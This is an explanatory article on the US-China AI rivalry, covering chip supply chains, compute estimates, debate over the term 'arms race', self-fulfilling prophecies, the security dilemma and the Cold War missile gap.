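# How talk of an AI arms race can produce one, and the US-China dispute over AI nationalism and decoupling

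## What are the United States and China said to be racing for?

The United States and China lead the world in artificial intelligence (AI), and since about 2017 politicians, executives and scholars have said that the two countries are racing each other for it. The race narrative is the claim that they are in a contest that one will win and the other will lose. Some people call this contest an arms race. Strictly, an arms race is a competition in which two rivals build up military power faster than usual, each in response to the other, and scholars disagree about whether the term fits. Critics say that the race narrative was false or exaggerated at first, and that governments have since created much of the rivalry by acting on it.

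### Three contests under one name

People use the words "AI race" for three different contests, and they often bring evidence about one of them into an argument about another.

One contest is military. Armed forces use AI to sort through intelligence, pick out targets, steer drones, and attack or defend computer networks. The competitors are the US military, China's People's Liberation Army, and the contractors and technology companies that sell to them. An advantage would matter in a war or in the threat of one. Outsiders can judge this contest least well because both sides keep most of the relevant facts secret.

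Another contest is to build frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models that exist at a given time. Some companies aim to go further and build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would do most cognitive tasks at least as well as capable humans, or superintelligence, which would be far more capable than humans at nearly all of them. Nobody knows whether the first to get there would gain a lead that nobody else could close. If so, this contest would have a finishing line, and coming second could be very damaging.

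The competitors in this race are companies. Stanford HAI's annual *AI Index Report 2026* attributes over 90% of the notable models of 2025 to industry. OpenAI released 19 of them, Google 12 and the Chinese company Alibaba 11. The United States had 50 and China 30, though the list is hand-picked and a model counts for a country if even one of its authors works there. Governments decide what these companies may sell abroad, which chips they may buy and what they must test before release. OpenAI competes with Google at least as directly as it does with Alibaba, so an American company can have reasons to hurry that have nothing to do with China.

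The race to spread AI through the economy is slower and has no obvious finishing line. It is about how many factories, hospitals and offices use AI, and how much they get out of it. The competitors are the companies that sell AI and, more loosely, every business that adopts it, while governments subsidise, regulate and buy. Both countries can gain at once, and it is hard to say who is ahead. Doubao, a chatbot from the Chinese company ByteDance, has 345 million monthly users, according to Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026), in *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*. Yet China's six leading AI firms together earn only about 10% of the AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, according to an October 2026 estimate in *Geopolitics of AI*, a collection of studies by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI's growth. This may be partly because many Chinese models are open-weight, meaning that the developer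 publishes the trained parameters and anyone can download and run the model, often without paying the developer.

The three contests are hard to separate because they use the same chips and often the same models. A model that finds flaws in software is useful to both a bank and an army. A Chinese company that cannot buy a chip for a weapons system also cannot buy it for a shopping app. A policy that officials defend on military grounds can therefore slow the other side's whole economy, and the other side may well judge the policy by that effect.

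### How an AI chip gets made, and who can stop it

Both countries try to secure compute, the computing power that companies use to train and run AI. Producing it takes a long chain of suppliers. Liu and Turobov (2026), in *AI supply chain country report*, divide this chain into 14 layers and 137 elements, from helium to data-centre capacity, and find American and Chinese firms in most or all layers. But this breadth does not protect either country if a single missing element can halt production. A chokepoint is a stage of a supply chain with so few suppliers that whoever controls them can cut off others.

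Governments use chokepoints mainly through export controls, which forbid the sale of listed products to certain buyers unless the government grants a licence. The US government has controlled exports of the most advanced AI chips to China since 2022. *Tracking AI Chips*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, describes the aim as preventing adversaries from developing advanced AI capabilities.

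The chain starts with **chip design**, where the American company Nvidia dominates. Its chips supply over 60% of the world's AI compute, according to Stanford HAI. The strongest current chip from Huawei, the leading Chinese designer, is the Ascend 950. It does about half as much arithmetic per second as Nvidia's H100, which began shipping in 2022. Epoch AI expects Huawei to stay three to four years behind until at least 2030. Huawei makes up some of the difference by wiring more chips together. One of its systems joins 384 chips, compared with 72 in Nvidia's standard rack. But Nvidia's software is more mature, so its customers get more of their chips' theoretical performance.

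Nvidia has no chip factories, so it sends its designs for **fabrication** to TSMC, a company in Taiwan that makes almost every leading AI chip. Taiwan governs itself, but China's government claims it as Chinese territory, which worries everyone who depends on TSMC's factories there. US export rules reach TSMC because it uses American equipment and software, so the US government can stop it from making advanced chips for Chinese customers. Huawei relies instead on SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer. Epoch AI puts SMIC's best mass-production process at 113 million transistors per square millimetre, about half the density of the TSMC process used for Nvidia's newest chips.

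SMIC's difficulty is one step further back, in **lithography**, the printing of circuit patterns onto silicon with light. Only ASML, a Dutch company, makes the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the finest patterns, and export controls keep those machines out of China. SMIC has to use older machines that print coarser patterns. It can still make small features by exposing the same layer several times, but each extra pass lowers output, raises costs and adds chances for error. Epoch AI does not expect China to have its own advanced machines until after 2030. This may be the tightest chokepoint in the chain, and the US government shares control of it with the Dutch government, which decides what ASML may ship.

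**Memory** gets less attention but currently limits Huawei more than anything else. An AI chip spends much of its time waiting for data. Manufacturers shorten the wait by stacking memory chips and placing the stacks beside the processor, connected by thousands of tiny wires. Nearly all of this high-bandwidth memory comes from two South Korean companies, SK Hynix and Samsung, and the American company Micron. Huawei's leading chip of 2025 contained Korean memory and processors made by TSMC, according to a teardown. Chinese memory makers are expanding, but Epoch AI estimates that if Huawei had to rely on them alone, its output of compute could stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. Half of the 1.5 million chips that Huawei will probably make in 2026 appear to use a slower kind of memory that is easier to get.

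Finished chips go into **data centres**, and at this stage China is much better placed. It has over 24 gigawatts of data-centre capacity of all kinds, against 56 in the United States, by the count of Everlyn and colleagues. It also has plenty of electricity, and Yew and Wen (2026), in *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage China has*, think this could help it narrow the gap. But Chinese operators lack good chips. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, studied satellite images of a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia that is probably one of China's largest. They worked out how much power the buildings could use from the cooling equipment on the roofs, and which chips were likely to be inside from Epoch AI's own estimates of Huawei's chip sales. They estimated that the site has the equivalent of 81,000 H100s, with a plausible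 range of 36,000 to 141,000. That is about 7% of the compute at the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

China's own chokepoint is in the **minerals** used to make this hardware. Chinese plants refine most of the world's rare earths, which manufacturers need for the magnets in precision motors, and nearly all of its gallium, which goes into power electronics and the lasers that carry data between servers. Other countries have the ores but few plants to refine them, and new plants take years to build. China could therefore hurt foreign manufacturers quickly by refusing to license exports. Its cheap electricity is an advantage at home, but China can't hurt other countries by withholding it.

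So each government can hurt the other, and neither country can make a leading AI chip alone. New American factories will not change that soon, because they still depend on TSMC, SK Hynix and ASML, as Radar Digital's *AI chips in the US* describes. Epoch AI estimated that China is nonetheless 2.7 times as exposed to semiconductor supply shocks as the United States, after tracing chips through both economies and modelling a shock in Taiwan and a break in trade.

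This dependence gives each government a motive to do without the other country. Decoupling means deliberately separating two economies' trade, investment, technology and research. AI nationalism is the policy of developing and controlling AI at home for national advantage and limiting foreign access to it. The British investor Ian Hogarth used the term as the title of a 2018 essay.

### Where the two countries stand in December 2026

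Chinese models trail American ones by a matter of months. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how far an open-weight model lags by finding the first day on which a publicly available closed model had scored as high on a common index of tests. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, with a score of 337. An American closed model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, had reached that level 93 days earlier, and its successor, Claude Fable 5.2, had the highest score of any model, 368. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

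Raschka's three-month figure compares open models with closed ones. It reflects the gap between the two countries only because the open leader happens to be Chinese and the closed leaders American. The figure also depends on the date. The lag was 64 days when Moonshot published Kimi's weights on November 4, and it grew by a day each day afterwards. Willison (2026) noted in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that when the model launched in October, only one publicly available model scored higher on a different index. Averages are steadier, and Epoch AI found that open-weight models trailed closed ones by four months on average in the first part of 2026. None of these comparisons covers models that companies have built but not released.

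The lag is longer for cyberattack and defence, the ability with the most obvious military use. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put it at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put it at six to seven months. The two groups ran different tests, so the higher October figure doesn't show that the gap has begun to widen again.

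The gap in compute is far larger. Epoch AI used customs records and production data to trace where AI chips have gone since 2022, and found that 72% of the compute is in the United States and about 10% is in China, including the chips China makes itself. China's share is even smaller when measured by ownership. Epoch AI estimates that at the end of 2025 Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI compute, while five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71%.

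The ownership figure leaves out smuggled chips. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, roughly a third of all the compute there, but the true number could be between 290,000 and 1.6 million. Chinese companies also rent chips in other countries. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* includes these too and estimates that China can use about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with a range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. New production favours the United States even more heavily than the existing stock does. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to produce the equivalent of 23 million H100s in 2026 and Huawei 880,000.

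Chinese companies have thus stayed within months of the American leaders with a fraction of their computing power, and how they do it is one of the disputes between the two governments. The figures show a real competition at the end of 2026, but they don't show whether the United States and China were already racing when people first said they were, or began to race because enough people believed it.

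## Is "arms race" the right name?

Politicians use "arms race" loosely, but scholars of international relations use it only when rivals arm with each other in mind, build up faster than normal, and respond to each other's moves. The political scientist Michael Wallace set out a demanding version of this definition in 1979, and Paul Scharre (2021) tested military AI against it in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*.

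Wallace's definition requires military spending to grow abnormally fast in at least two countries at once. The rivalry itself has to drive the growth, so a government that orders warships mainly to keep its shipyards open is not in an arms race. The countries must also be roughly equal in strength and shape their defence policies around each other. Wallace put normal growth at 4 to 5% a year after inflation, and growth in an arms race at above 10%, sometimes reaching 20 or 25%. Other scholars use different thresholds or none, but they commonly look for a rapid build-up. Without that requirement, the term would cover almost all military purchasing, because armies constantly replace old equipment, usually with some enemy in mind.

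### The case against the term

Heather Roff, a researcher at Cambridge, objected to the word "arms" in a 2019 essay, "The frame problem". Roff argued that warfare is only one part of a competition over AI "in all sectors of multiple economies" (quoted in Mecklin, 2019, *Dealing realistically with the artificial intelligence revolution*). Roff also feared that military language would lead to policies that escalate the rivalry. Scharre likewise compares AI to electricity or the internal combustion engine rather than to a missile. The comparison is a good one, but the military stakes can still be large. Scharre points out that early industrialisation helped Europeans to occupy or control over 80% of the world's land by 1914.

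Other critics ask what the two countries are racing towards. In *Artificial Intelligence Isn't an Arms Race*, republished by the Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank, Pascal and Hwang (2019) found it unclear what "winning" would mean for a set of techniques that can label photographs or compose symphonies. Writing three years before ChatGPT, they expected AI to bring only small improvements to existing weapons for the foreseeable future. Russia and Ukraine now both use drones that can find and destroy targets without a human's explicit permission, according to *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026).

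Arbel and Tokson argue that the contest has no finishing line and that leads don't last, because competitors copy each other so quickly. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, its first model trained to reason at length before answering. The Chinese company DeepSeek released a comparable model, R1, four months later. Arbel and Tokson accept that some leads last for decades, as in stealth aircraft and the most advanced lithography, but these depend on factories and manufacturing skill that are much harder to copy. All this counts against the idea of a race that somebody wins, but less against the name "arms race", since the naval and nuclear arms races had no finishing line either.

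Scharre's main evidence is the share of the US defence budget spent on AI. Bloomberg Government, a research and news service, identified $5 billion of AI research and development in the budget for fiscal year 2020, about 0.7% of the total. In an October 2025 interview with Luisa Rodriguez, Scharre still put AI at roughly 1% of the budget. He described an "adoption competition", in which the military that is best at putting the technology to use gains the advantage.

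These figures show that military AI spending is small, but Wallace's test measures growth. The US defence budget has since passed $1 trillion, so 1% of it is over $10 billion. AI spending may therefore have doubled in about six years, which is around 12% a year before inflation. That is close to Wallace's threshold, but the two estimates are too rough to show whether it is above or below. The threshold was also for military spending as a whole, and growth in 1% of the budget has little effect on the total.

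James Lewis, writing for CEPA, a Washington think tank, notes that in earlier arms races anyone could see who was ahead by counting battleships or missiles. Nobody can compare software this way, and Lewis concludes that the arms race metaphor is useless as a measure. But rivals who can't count each other's weapons may also assume the worst. Scharre told Rodriguez that two militaries might be unable to tell whose drone-swarm software was better without fighting.

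The related term "AI cold war", which spread after 2018, describes a contest between two powers that forces everyone else to take sides. Bryson and Malikova (2021), in *Is There an AI Cold War?*, suspect that the investor Kai-Fu Lee made the phrase popular while protesting against it.

They tested the claim that only two powers matter. They listed the companies that had registered at least two international patents in one AI category in 2019, then added up these companies' patents and stock-market value by region. On both measures the United States was far ahead of China, Europe and the rest of the world put together. Europe had about as many patents as China. They also found that a slide popular at policy conferences made China look nearly as strong as the United States by labelling all of Asia's technology companies "China".

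Bryson and Malikova admit that both measures are weak. For example, Apple sometimes prefers secrecy to patents, and Huawei has no stock-market value because its shares aren't publicly traded. AI development has also changed since 2019. The counts of notable models for 2025 suggest a contest between two countries much more than the patents did, though the United States is still the one clear leader in compute.

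### The case for the term

Geist (2016), in *It's already too late to stop the AI arms race*, took the other side early on. Campaigners were trying to prevent an arms race by getting governments to ban autonomous weapons. Geist replied that AI research and defence had been connected for so long that the race was already well under way, and that a ban would miss some of the riskiest military uses of AI, which don't involve a machine choosing its own targets. Geist wanted researchers to help manage the race by monitoring new AI weapons and talking informally with their counterparts in rival countries, so that governments could later agree on arms control. Geist based this argument on the military's long involvement in AI, not on any rate of growth, so Geist and Scharre could agree on most of the facts and still disagree about whether to call it an arms race.

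In *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026) treat the matter as settled, calling arms race dynamics "already observable". They also say that battlefield-tested AI is already spreading and that China, Russia, Iran and North Korea exchange military knowledge. This is good evidence of military competition, but it doesn't measure how fast anyone is arming.

American officials have supplied much of the language. The White House titled its 2025 AI Action Plan "Winning the Race" and described the country as being in "a race to achieve global dominance". Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth has said of military AI that "speed wins", and that moving too slowly is riskier than using systems that don't reliably do what people intend. Democrats talk this way too. Senator Chuck Schumer has warned that if America falls behind China on AI, it will fall behind everywhere. These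 statements leave little doubt that American officials see China as the rival. They are weaker evidence of a build-up, because politicians also bring up the race to get other things they want. Senator Ted Cruz, for example, used it to argue against European-style regulation.

Chinese officials prefer other words to "arms race". In 2021 they said a large US technology bill reflected "cold war zero-sum thinking". Xi Jinping and Donald Trump agreed in Washington in September 2026 that their countries should use their respective strengths rather than guard against each other, according to *Beyond the AI 'race' metaphor* (2026), an article by outside contributor Edemilson Paraná in the Chinese state magazine *Beijing Review*. Paraná accepts that the technological rivalry is real but argues that talk of a race serves American companies that want investment and light regulation.

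Yet in 2017 China's government set a goal of becoming the global leader in AI by 2030, as CNAS's *Killer Apps* (2019) records. Leading means being ahead of other countries, so rejecting the word "race" doesn't settle whether China is competing with them. But the goal doesn't show that China is arming against anyone, since a government can want to lead an industry mainly to help its own economy.

### How the three contests measure up

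The United States, at least, has clear rivals in military AI. In 2023 the Pentagon launched a programme called Replicator to counter China with large numbers of cheap drones (Defense One, 2026). The Senate committee that writes the defence budget put China first among the threats in its *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027*. But it also named Russia, Iran and North Korea, and it wants the armed forces to learn faster from recent wars, so China explains only part of the spending.

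The growth is harder to judge. In late 2025 the Pentagon folded Replicator into a new office, the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon officials broadly detail $55 billion drone plan under DAWG* (2026) reports that the office received $225.9 million for fiscal year 2026 and that the Pentagon requested $54.6 billion for 2027, an increase of about 24,000%. That percentage is misleading. A Pentagon official told Task & Purpose that the new request combines spending on all unmanned systems, including training and maintenance. The total for drones and defences against them is a fairer measure. ExecutiveGov puts that request at over $74 billion, triple the 2026 level and still far above Wallace's threshold. But drones are not the same as AI, and people still steer most drones in Ukraine by remote control.

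Congress may not provide the money. All but $1 billion of the new office's request depends on a separate $350 billion spending bill, and in November 2026 the chairman of the House Armed Services Committee said that a bill of that size was "not going to happen", according to Newsroom America's *Senate appropriators unveil $1.1T Pentagon spending bill* (2026). The Senate committee has moved nearly $69 billion of the administration's one-time requests into the regular budget, according to its *Defense, 2027*. But about $50 billion of that appears to be for munitions and a missile shield, leaving at most $19 billion for drones and everything else.

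Whether the whole defence budget grows at the pace of an arms race depends on the same bill. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026) puts the full request at $1.5 trillion, 42% more than the year before. Without the extra $350 billion, the increase would be about 9% before inflation, which is under Wallace's threshold. Drone spending could still rise quickly even if the total budget doesn't. Smith (2026), in *Pentagon Weighs Cutting Legacy Weapons to Fund Drones*, reports that the Pentagon would consider giving up expensive conventional weapons to protect drone spending.

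Less is known about China's military spending on AI, because its government doesn't publish the figure. China's total defence spending has risen by 60% since 2014, according to 19FortyFive's *The U.S. Military Has a Problem*. If that rise took about ten years, it averaged a little under 5% a year, which Wallace would call normal. The total could hide a rapid shift from older weapons to AI, but nobody can show this from public budgets. So military AI has the right kind of rivals for an arms race, and the United States has asked for growth on that scale. But we lack evidence that both militaries are growing at that pace because of each other.

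**Frontier models** easily meet the requirement of fast growth. Epoch AI's estimates imply that the world had very roughly 20 million H100-equivalents of AI compute at the end of 2025, and Epoch expects Nvidia alone to make 23 million more in 2026. Developers also respond to each other within months, as DeepSeek did to o1, but they respond to domestic rivals as well as foreign ones. OpenAI overtook Google using a design that Google had published, and Meta reportedly set up "war rooms" to work out how DeepSeek had built R1. Most of these companies would be investing heavily even without a Chinese competitor, and Wallace excluded growth of that kind. This growth would become part of an arms race if governments began directing the companies' work for military ends, or if armed forces came to depend on whichever model was newest.

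Chips are the clearest case of the US and Chinese governments acting with each other in mind. The United States restricts sales of advanced chips to China, and China restricted exports of rare earths and magnets in 2025. Chip production is also growing fast, though Nvidia is so far ahead of Huawei that the two sides are nowhere near equal. But most of these chips go to commercial data centres rather than military use, and much of what the two governments do is closer to a blockade than to an arms race, because it is meant to stop the other side from building rather than to build more themselves.

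### What each name recommends

People who accept the term "arms race" want different things. Geist wanted arms control. Ferguson (2026), in *The Strategic Logic of the AI Arms Race*, wants the United States and Europe to reverse the decline of their defence industries. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) take the comparison with nuclear weapons furthest. They propose that states threaten to sabotage any project that seeks sole control of the most powerful AI, to deter one another from trying. Their proposal makes sense only if AI offers a decisive advantage and rivals can see who is about to gain it.

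Calling the rivalry a "cold war" puts the pressure on third countries. In 2020 the French commentator Laurent Alexandre told a Council of Europe committee that a technological world war between the United States and China had already begun, and that Europe was philosophising about ethics instead of fighting. On this view, regulation is a luxury and Europe has to pick a side. Bryson and Malikova worry that companies may spread the idea to avoid regulation, though they accept that many who repeat it are sincere.

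A "marathon" is still a race, but governments that expect a long one have reason to invest in power stations, training and the use of AI across the economy, and little reason to skip safety tests to gain a few weeks. Scharre's term "adoption competition" suggests the same priorities.

"Competition" makes AI sound like other industries. Arbel and Tokson want the US government to weigh the costs and benefits of AI rules as it does for medicines or cars, and Pascal and Hwang want it to compete with China in some areas and cooperate in others. But the word can make the military side sound harmless. For that side, Scharre prefers "security dilemma", in which steps a state takes for its own safety make its rival less safe, so the rival responds in kind. The remedy is then to reassure the rival as well as keep up with it. Scharre thinks the danger is real even when spending is low, because militaries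 that fear falling behind may field systems they haven't properly tested or let machines make decisions too fast for people to control.

All these names leave open whether going faster helps the country that does it. Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, accepts that AI developers are racing but doubts that this is clearly an arms race. Grace's reason is that speed may be bad even for the developer that gets there first, just as a city gains nothing by hurrying to bring in a Trojan horse before its neighbour does.

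## How can belief in a race bring one about?

Critics of the race narrative think that people who keep saying there is a race can cause one. The idea goes back to the American sociologist Robert Merton, who described in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948) how a false belief can lead to "a new behavior which makes the originally false conception come true".

Merton's example is an imaginary bank in 1932, the Last National Bank. It is financially sound, but a rumour goes round that it can't pay its debts. Depositors queue to withdraw their savings, and others see the queue, panic and join it. Even a sound bank can't repay everyone at once, because it has lent out much of the money, so it fails within two days. The rumour was false when it started, but the people who spread it can now cite the bank's failure as proof that they were right.

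Merton thought the same thing could happen between countries. Suppose two governments believe that war between them is inevitable. Each sees the other's moves as offensive and answers with moves it considers defensive. Stockpiles grow on both sides, and eventually, Merton wrote, "the anticipation of war helps create the actuality".

### Prophecies and warnings

Many predictions would come true whether or not anyone believed them. If the bank had already been insolvent, for example, it would have failed even without a panic. Biggs (2011), in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, separates such predictions from self-fulfilling ones by asking what would have happened if people had believed something else. A self-fulfilling prophecy would not have come true without the belief. If China's government had already decided to race for AI, then Americans who said so were giving a true warning, even if what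 they said annoyed people in Beijing.

A warning can also prevent what it predicts. Merton called this a "suicidal prophecy" and mentioned it only in a footnote, but it matters a great deal in arguments about rivals. If engineers warn that a river will flood a town, and the town raises the banks in time, the dry streets don't prove the engineers wrong. Similarly, someone who warned that China would overtake the United States in AI can say it hasn't because Washington listened. Critics can't refute this just by saying China is still behind.

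Biggs adds that in a self-fulfilling prophecy, the people involved must misunderstand what is going on. British drivers keep to the left because they expect other drivers to, but none of them thinks the left is naturally the correct side. Their expectation sustains itself without any mistake. Two governments could be in a similar position, each racing only because the other is, and both knowing it. They would be in a kind of trap that game theorists have studied closely, but they would not be fulfilling a prophecy in Merton's sense.

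Researchers have found in schools that false beliefs can make themselves true, though the effect was modest. They told teachers that certain pupils showed special promise, when in fact they had picked the pupils at random. When they did this at the start of the school year, about 63% of the chosen pupils later scored above the median of the others on an IQ test, compared with the 50% expected with no effect.

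The evidence on banks supports Merton less well. Biggs reports that runs forced some sound American banks to suspend withdrawals, but that there is little evidence that runs often destroyed sound banks. Even in the Chicago panic of 1932, the setting for Merton's story, the banks that failed had been weaker beforehand than those that survived. Large depositors knew more about the banks' finances and kept their money in the sound ones. A false belief seems less likely to become self-fulfilling when enough of the people whose actions matter can check it.

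### The security dilemma

Governments usually can't check what other states intend, and this traps them in what the political scientist John Herz in 1950 called the security dilemma. No world government protects states from each other, so each has to protect itself. They can end up arming against each other even if none of them wants a war.

Robert Jervis, another political scientist, argued in 1978 that the security dilemma is worst when attacking is easier than defending and nobody can tell offensive preparations from defensive ones. Building a fortress alarms the neighbours less than building tanks, because a fortress can't be used to invade them.

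AI is more like the tanks, or worse, because nobody can tell from outside a data centre whether its chips will be used for shopping recommendations or for planning air raids. It is less clear whether AI makes attacking easier. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes a fear that advanced AI could find the submarines and mobile launchers that a nuclear power relies on to strike back after an attack. It also notes the political scientist James Fearon's view that countermeasures would prevent even a superintelligence from doing this. A government that wrongly believes it could lose its deterrent may still be quick to attack in a crisis.

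The prospect of superintelligence makes all this worse. If governments believe that whoever builds it first could dominate everyone else, a rival's research programme looks like a threat to their survival. Rendall and colleagues think many policymakers will probably dismiss superintelligence as science fiction for now. In their view, this makes governments careless about losing control of AI, but also less likely to attack a rival to stop it from building superintelligence. People who persuade governments to take superintelligence seriously may therefore reduce the first danger and increase the second, depending on what else they tell them.

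A security dilemma can arise from uncertainty alone, while Merton's self-fulfilling prophecy starts with a false belief. The two work together when somebody goes from "we don't know what they are doing" to "they are racing us".

### From a claim to a race

The process begins when people claim that a rival is racing and that losing would be a disaster. Officials then have to estimate how far the rival has got. With little evidence, they tend to ask what it could do rather than what it probably will do, because underestimating a rival could be much worse than overestimating it. Biggs finds the same reasoning in a bank run. A depositor who withdraws money from a sound bank loses very little, while one who leaves it in a failing bank may lose everything, and waiting for better information adds to the risk.

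In AI, the harm from underestimating a rival can seem almost unlimited. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, the idea that the first country to reach AGI would gain lasting dominance became popular in US policy circles after the release of ChatGPT. Anyone who accepts this idea can justify nearly any precaution, even against a rival that probably isn't trying to reach AGI first.

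Governments then act on worst-case estimates by spending more, keeping more of their own work secret, and stopping the rival from buying things it might use. As a side effect, the secrecy leaves the rival with less information, so its officials have to make worst-case estimates of their own.

The rival sees the spending and the restrictions but has to guess at the motives. American officials may regard a ban on chip sales as a precaution against a possible threat, while Chinese officials may see a stronger country trying to hold theirs back. Chinese officials can react to the ban without accepting anything Americans say about AI. Biggs compares this kind of conflict to police charging a crowd because they think it is violent. People in the crowd fight back because the police are hitting them, even if they came to protest peacefully.

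Chinese leaders might also react because they believe what Americans say. Werner (2024), in *The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable*, points out that when American executives tell Washington that the leader in AI will dominate the world, people in Beijing hear it too. If they believe it, they have good reason to try to catch up, or to stop anyone from getting there, for example by cutting off the supply of chips from Taiwan. This should lead to different policies than a reaction to restrictions would. A government reacting to restrictions will try to replace whatever it can no longer buy, while one that believes the American claim will invest heavily in AGI.

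Once the rival has responded, people can cite its response as proof of the original claim. Merton called this a "reign of error", because real events seem to confirm the mistake. Werner thinks this had already happened by 2024. The United States had restricted chip exports, and China had restricted exports of gallium and germanium and set up a $47.5 billion fund for its chip industry. Americans could then present China's measures as further evidence of its ambitions. This account is plausible, but the fund is weak evidence for it, because it was the third of its kind in a decade and China had set up the first two before the US controls of 2022.

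Rivals can make matters worse by bluffing. *Why policy makers should beware claims of new 'arms races'*, in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, cites the AI researcher Missy Cummings, who warns that AI advances are fairly easy to fake and that other countries might spend heavily to match abilities that nobody has.

### Who keeps the belief alive

Jack Snyder, in *Myths of Empire* (1991), gave one reason why false beliefs about a rival often survive contrary evidence. He argued that great powers such as imperial Germany and Japan took on more enemies than they could defeat partly because a few groups gained a great deal from arms and expansion. Everyone else shared the costs and barely noticed their own part. These groups also made deals with each other. In Germany before 1914, industrialists and the navy got a fleet that alarmed Britain, and landowners got grain tariffs that angered Russia.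 To win public support for these policies, their backers exaggerated the threat from abroad, and in time many leaders came to believe their own exaggerations.

Belief in a race can bring one about without anyone lying. Biggs gives the example of homeopaths who sincerely believe in a useless remedy. They inspire more confidence, get a stronger placebo effect and attract more patients than their doubtful colleagues. Similarly, if governments and investors give more money and attention to defence analysts and technology executives who are convinced of a threat, those people may gain influence.

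New agencies also give people a stake in the contest. Within a year of Sputnik, the United States created NASA and the military research agency now called DARPA. They did much valuable work that had nothing to do with the Soviet Union, but their budgets were easier to defend while the Soviet Union seemed to be ahead. The historian Lawrence Freedman argues in the Bennett School of Public Policy's *Reimagining the AI Arms Race* (2026) that such domestic pressures can drive a competition as much as any real need.

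Rivalry also tends to cut scientists off from each other, which removes one of the better ways for each side to find out what the other is doing. The Soviet Union kept foreigners out of most of its territory after the Second World War. According to *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, a study by Bird and Bird published by the CIA, Western intelligence agencies had no secret sources with access to Soviet missile programmes for most of the 1950s. A halt in publication can also cause alarm. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British journals had stopped printing work on nuclear fission, and wrote to Stalin that their scientists must be building a bomb. Flyorov was right, but he could have drawn the same conclusion if those scientists had stopped publishing on fission because they had moved to radar research.

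### What Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh feared

The best-known warning that this could happen with AI is *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2018), which considered the dangers of race rhetoric as well as those of an actual race. It warned in particular that developers in a hurry may cut corners on safety and governance, and that countries that see each other as competitors for a decisive advantage are more likely to come into conflict. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh thought the rhetoric partly reflected real changes, including China's announcement of its AI ambitions and the competition between companies for a small number of skilled researchers. They wanted to find other ways of describing AI development that would encourage people to work together.

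In a later talk, Ó hÉigeartaigh (2019) distinguished most AI competition, which then consisted of many separate contests with changing leaders, from a race to AGI, which might have room for only one winner. AGI was still speculative, but a race could begin if AGI came to seem close, whether or not it was. The last point on the slide about such a race is "Beliefs matter". Ó hÉigeartaigh also asked what would happen if somebody won, a question that a government worried about losing may not consider.

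The rhetoric can do harm even if no race follows. The British think tank Chatham House (2023) warned that governments that believe they are in a race might ignore ethical rules when an advantage seemed urgent enough, or treat the rules merely as a way of getting ahead. A country could do this even if its rival had never entered the race.

### The missile gap

The United States has built up its weapons before in response to a rival's lead that did not exist. In August 1957 the Soviet Union announced that it had tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), which could carry a nuclear warhead to America. In October it launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. Many Americans concluded that the Soviet Union would soon have far more ICBMs than the United States, and they called this expected difference the missile gap.

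Howard Stoertz, a CIA officer, reviewed the intelligence estimates for the agency in 1968. Stoertz's paper, in the CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1970), gives these numbers:

| Date of the US estimate | Soviet ICBMs |
|---|---|
| December 1957 | possibly 500 at some point between mid-1960 and mid-1961 |
| February 1960 | 140 to 200 on launchers by mid-1961 |
| September 1961 | 10 to 25 on launchers at that time |

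Even the last estimate was a little high. Daniel Ellsberg, who advised the US government on nuclear war, later put the true number of Soviet ICBMs at four, against about 40 American ones. The Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny*, by Greg Thielmann, reports that the Soviet Union had deployed only two by the end of 1960 and that the United States was never behind in deployed ICBMs during the supposed gap.

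The journalist Fred Kaplan, in a chapter that Bird and Bird reprint, traces the number 500 to an earlier scare about bombers. The US Air Force had thought that a Soviet factory was building its Bison bombers in batches of ten. CIA analysts noticed that the planes' tail numbers ran from 10 to 14 and then from 20 to 24, and worked out that the batches were of five. That would have meant giving up the forecast of 500 bombers and perhaps rethinking Soviet aims. According to Kaplan, after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, Air Force intelligence kept the figure of 500 but applied it to missiles instead of bombers.

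Once people expected hundreds of missiles, they explained away the lack of evidence for them. By the summer of 1958 the Soviet Union had tested only about six ICBMs. Thomas Lanphier, who worked for Convair, the maker of the American Atlas missile, knew that a new missile needed at least 20 tests. He decided that the CIA must be missing most of the Soviet tests, rather than that the missiles were a long way off, and took this theory to Senator Stuart Symington, a leading critic of the administration. Intelligence officers at the US bomber command even claimed that the Soviets were hiding missiles in barns and medieval monasteries.

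Most analysts were more careful. They had good evidence on how the Soviet missile worked but almost none on how many the Soviets were making. Stoertz writes that they would have preferred to give no numbers, but defence planners needed some. So the analysts estimated how many missiles the Soviet Union could build. Politicians then compared this figure with the number the United States planned to build, which Thielmann calls comparing apples and oranges. In January 1960 the defence secretary, Thomas Gates, finally told Congress that it was getting an estimate of what the Soviets probably would do, rather than what they could do.

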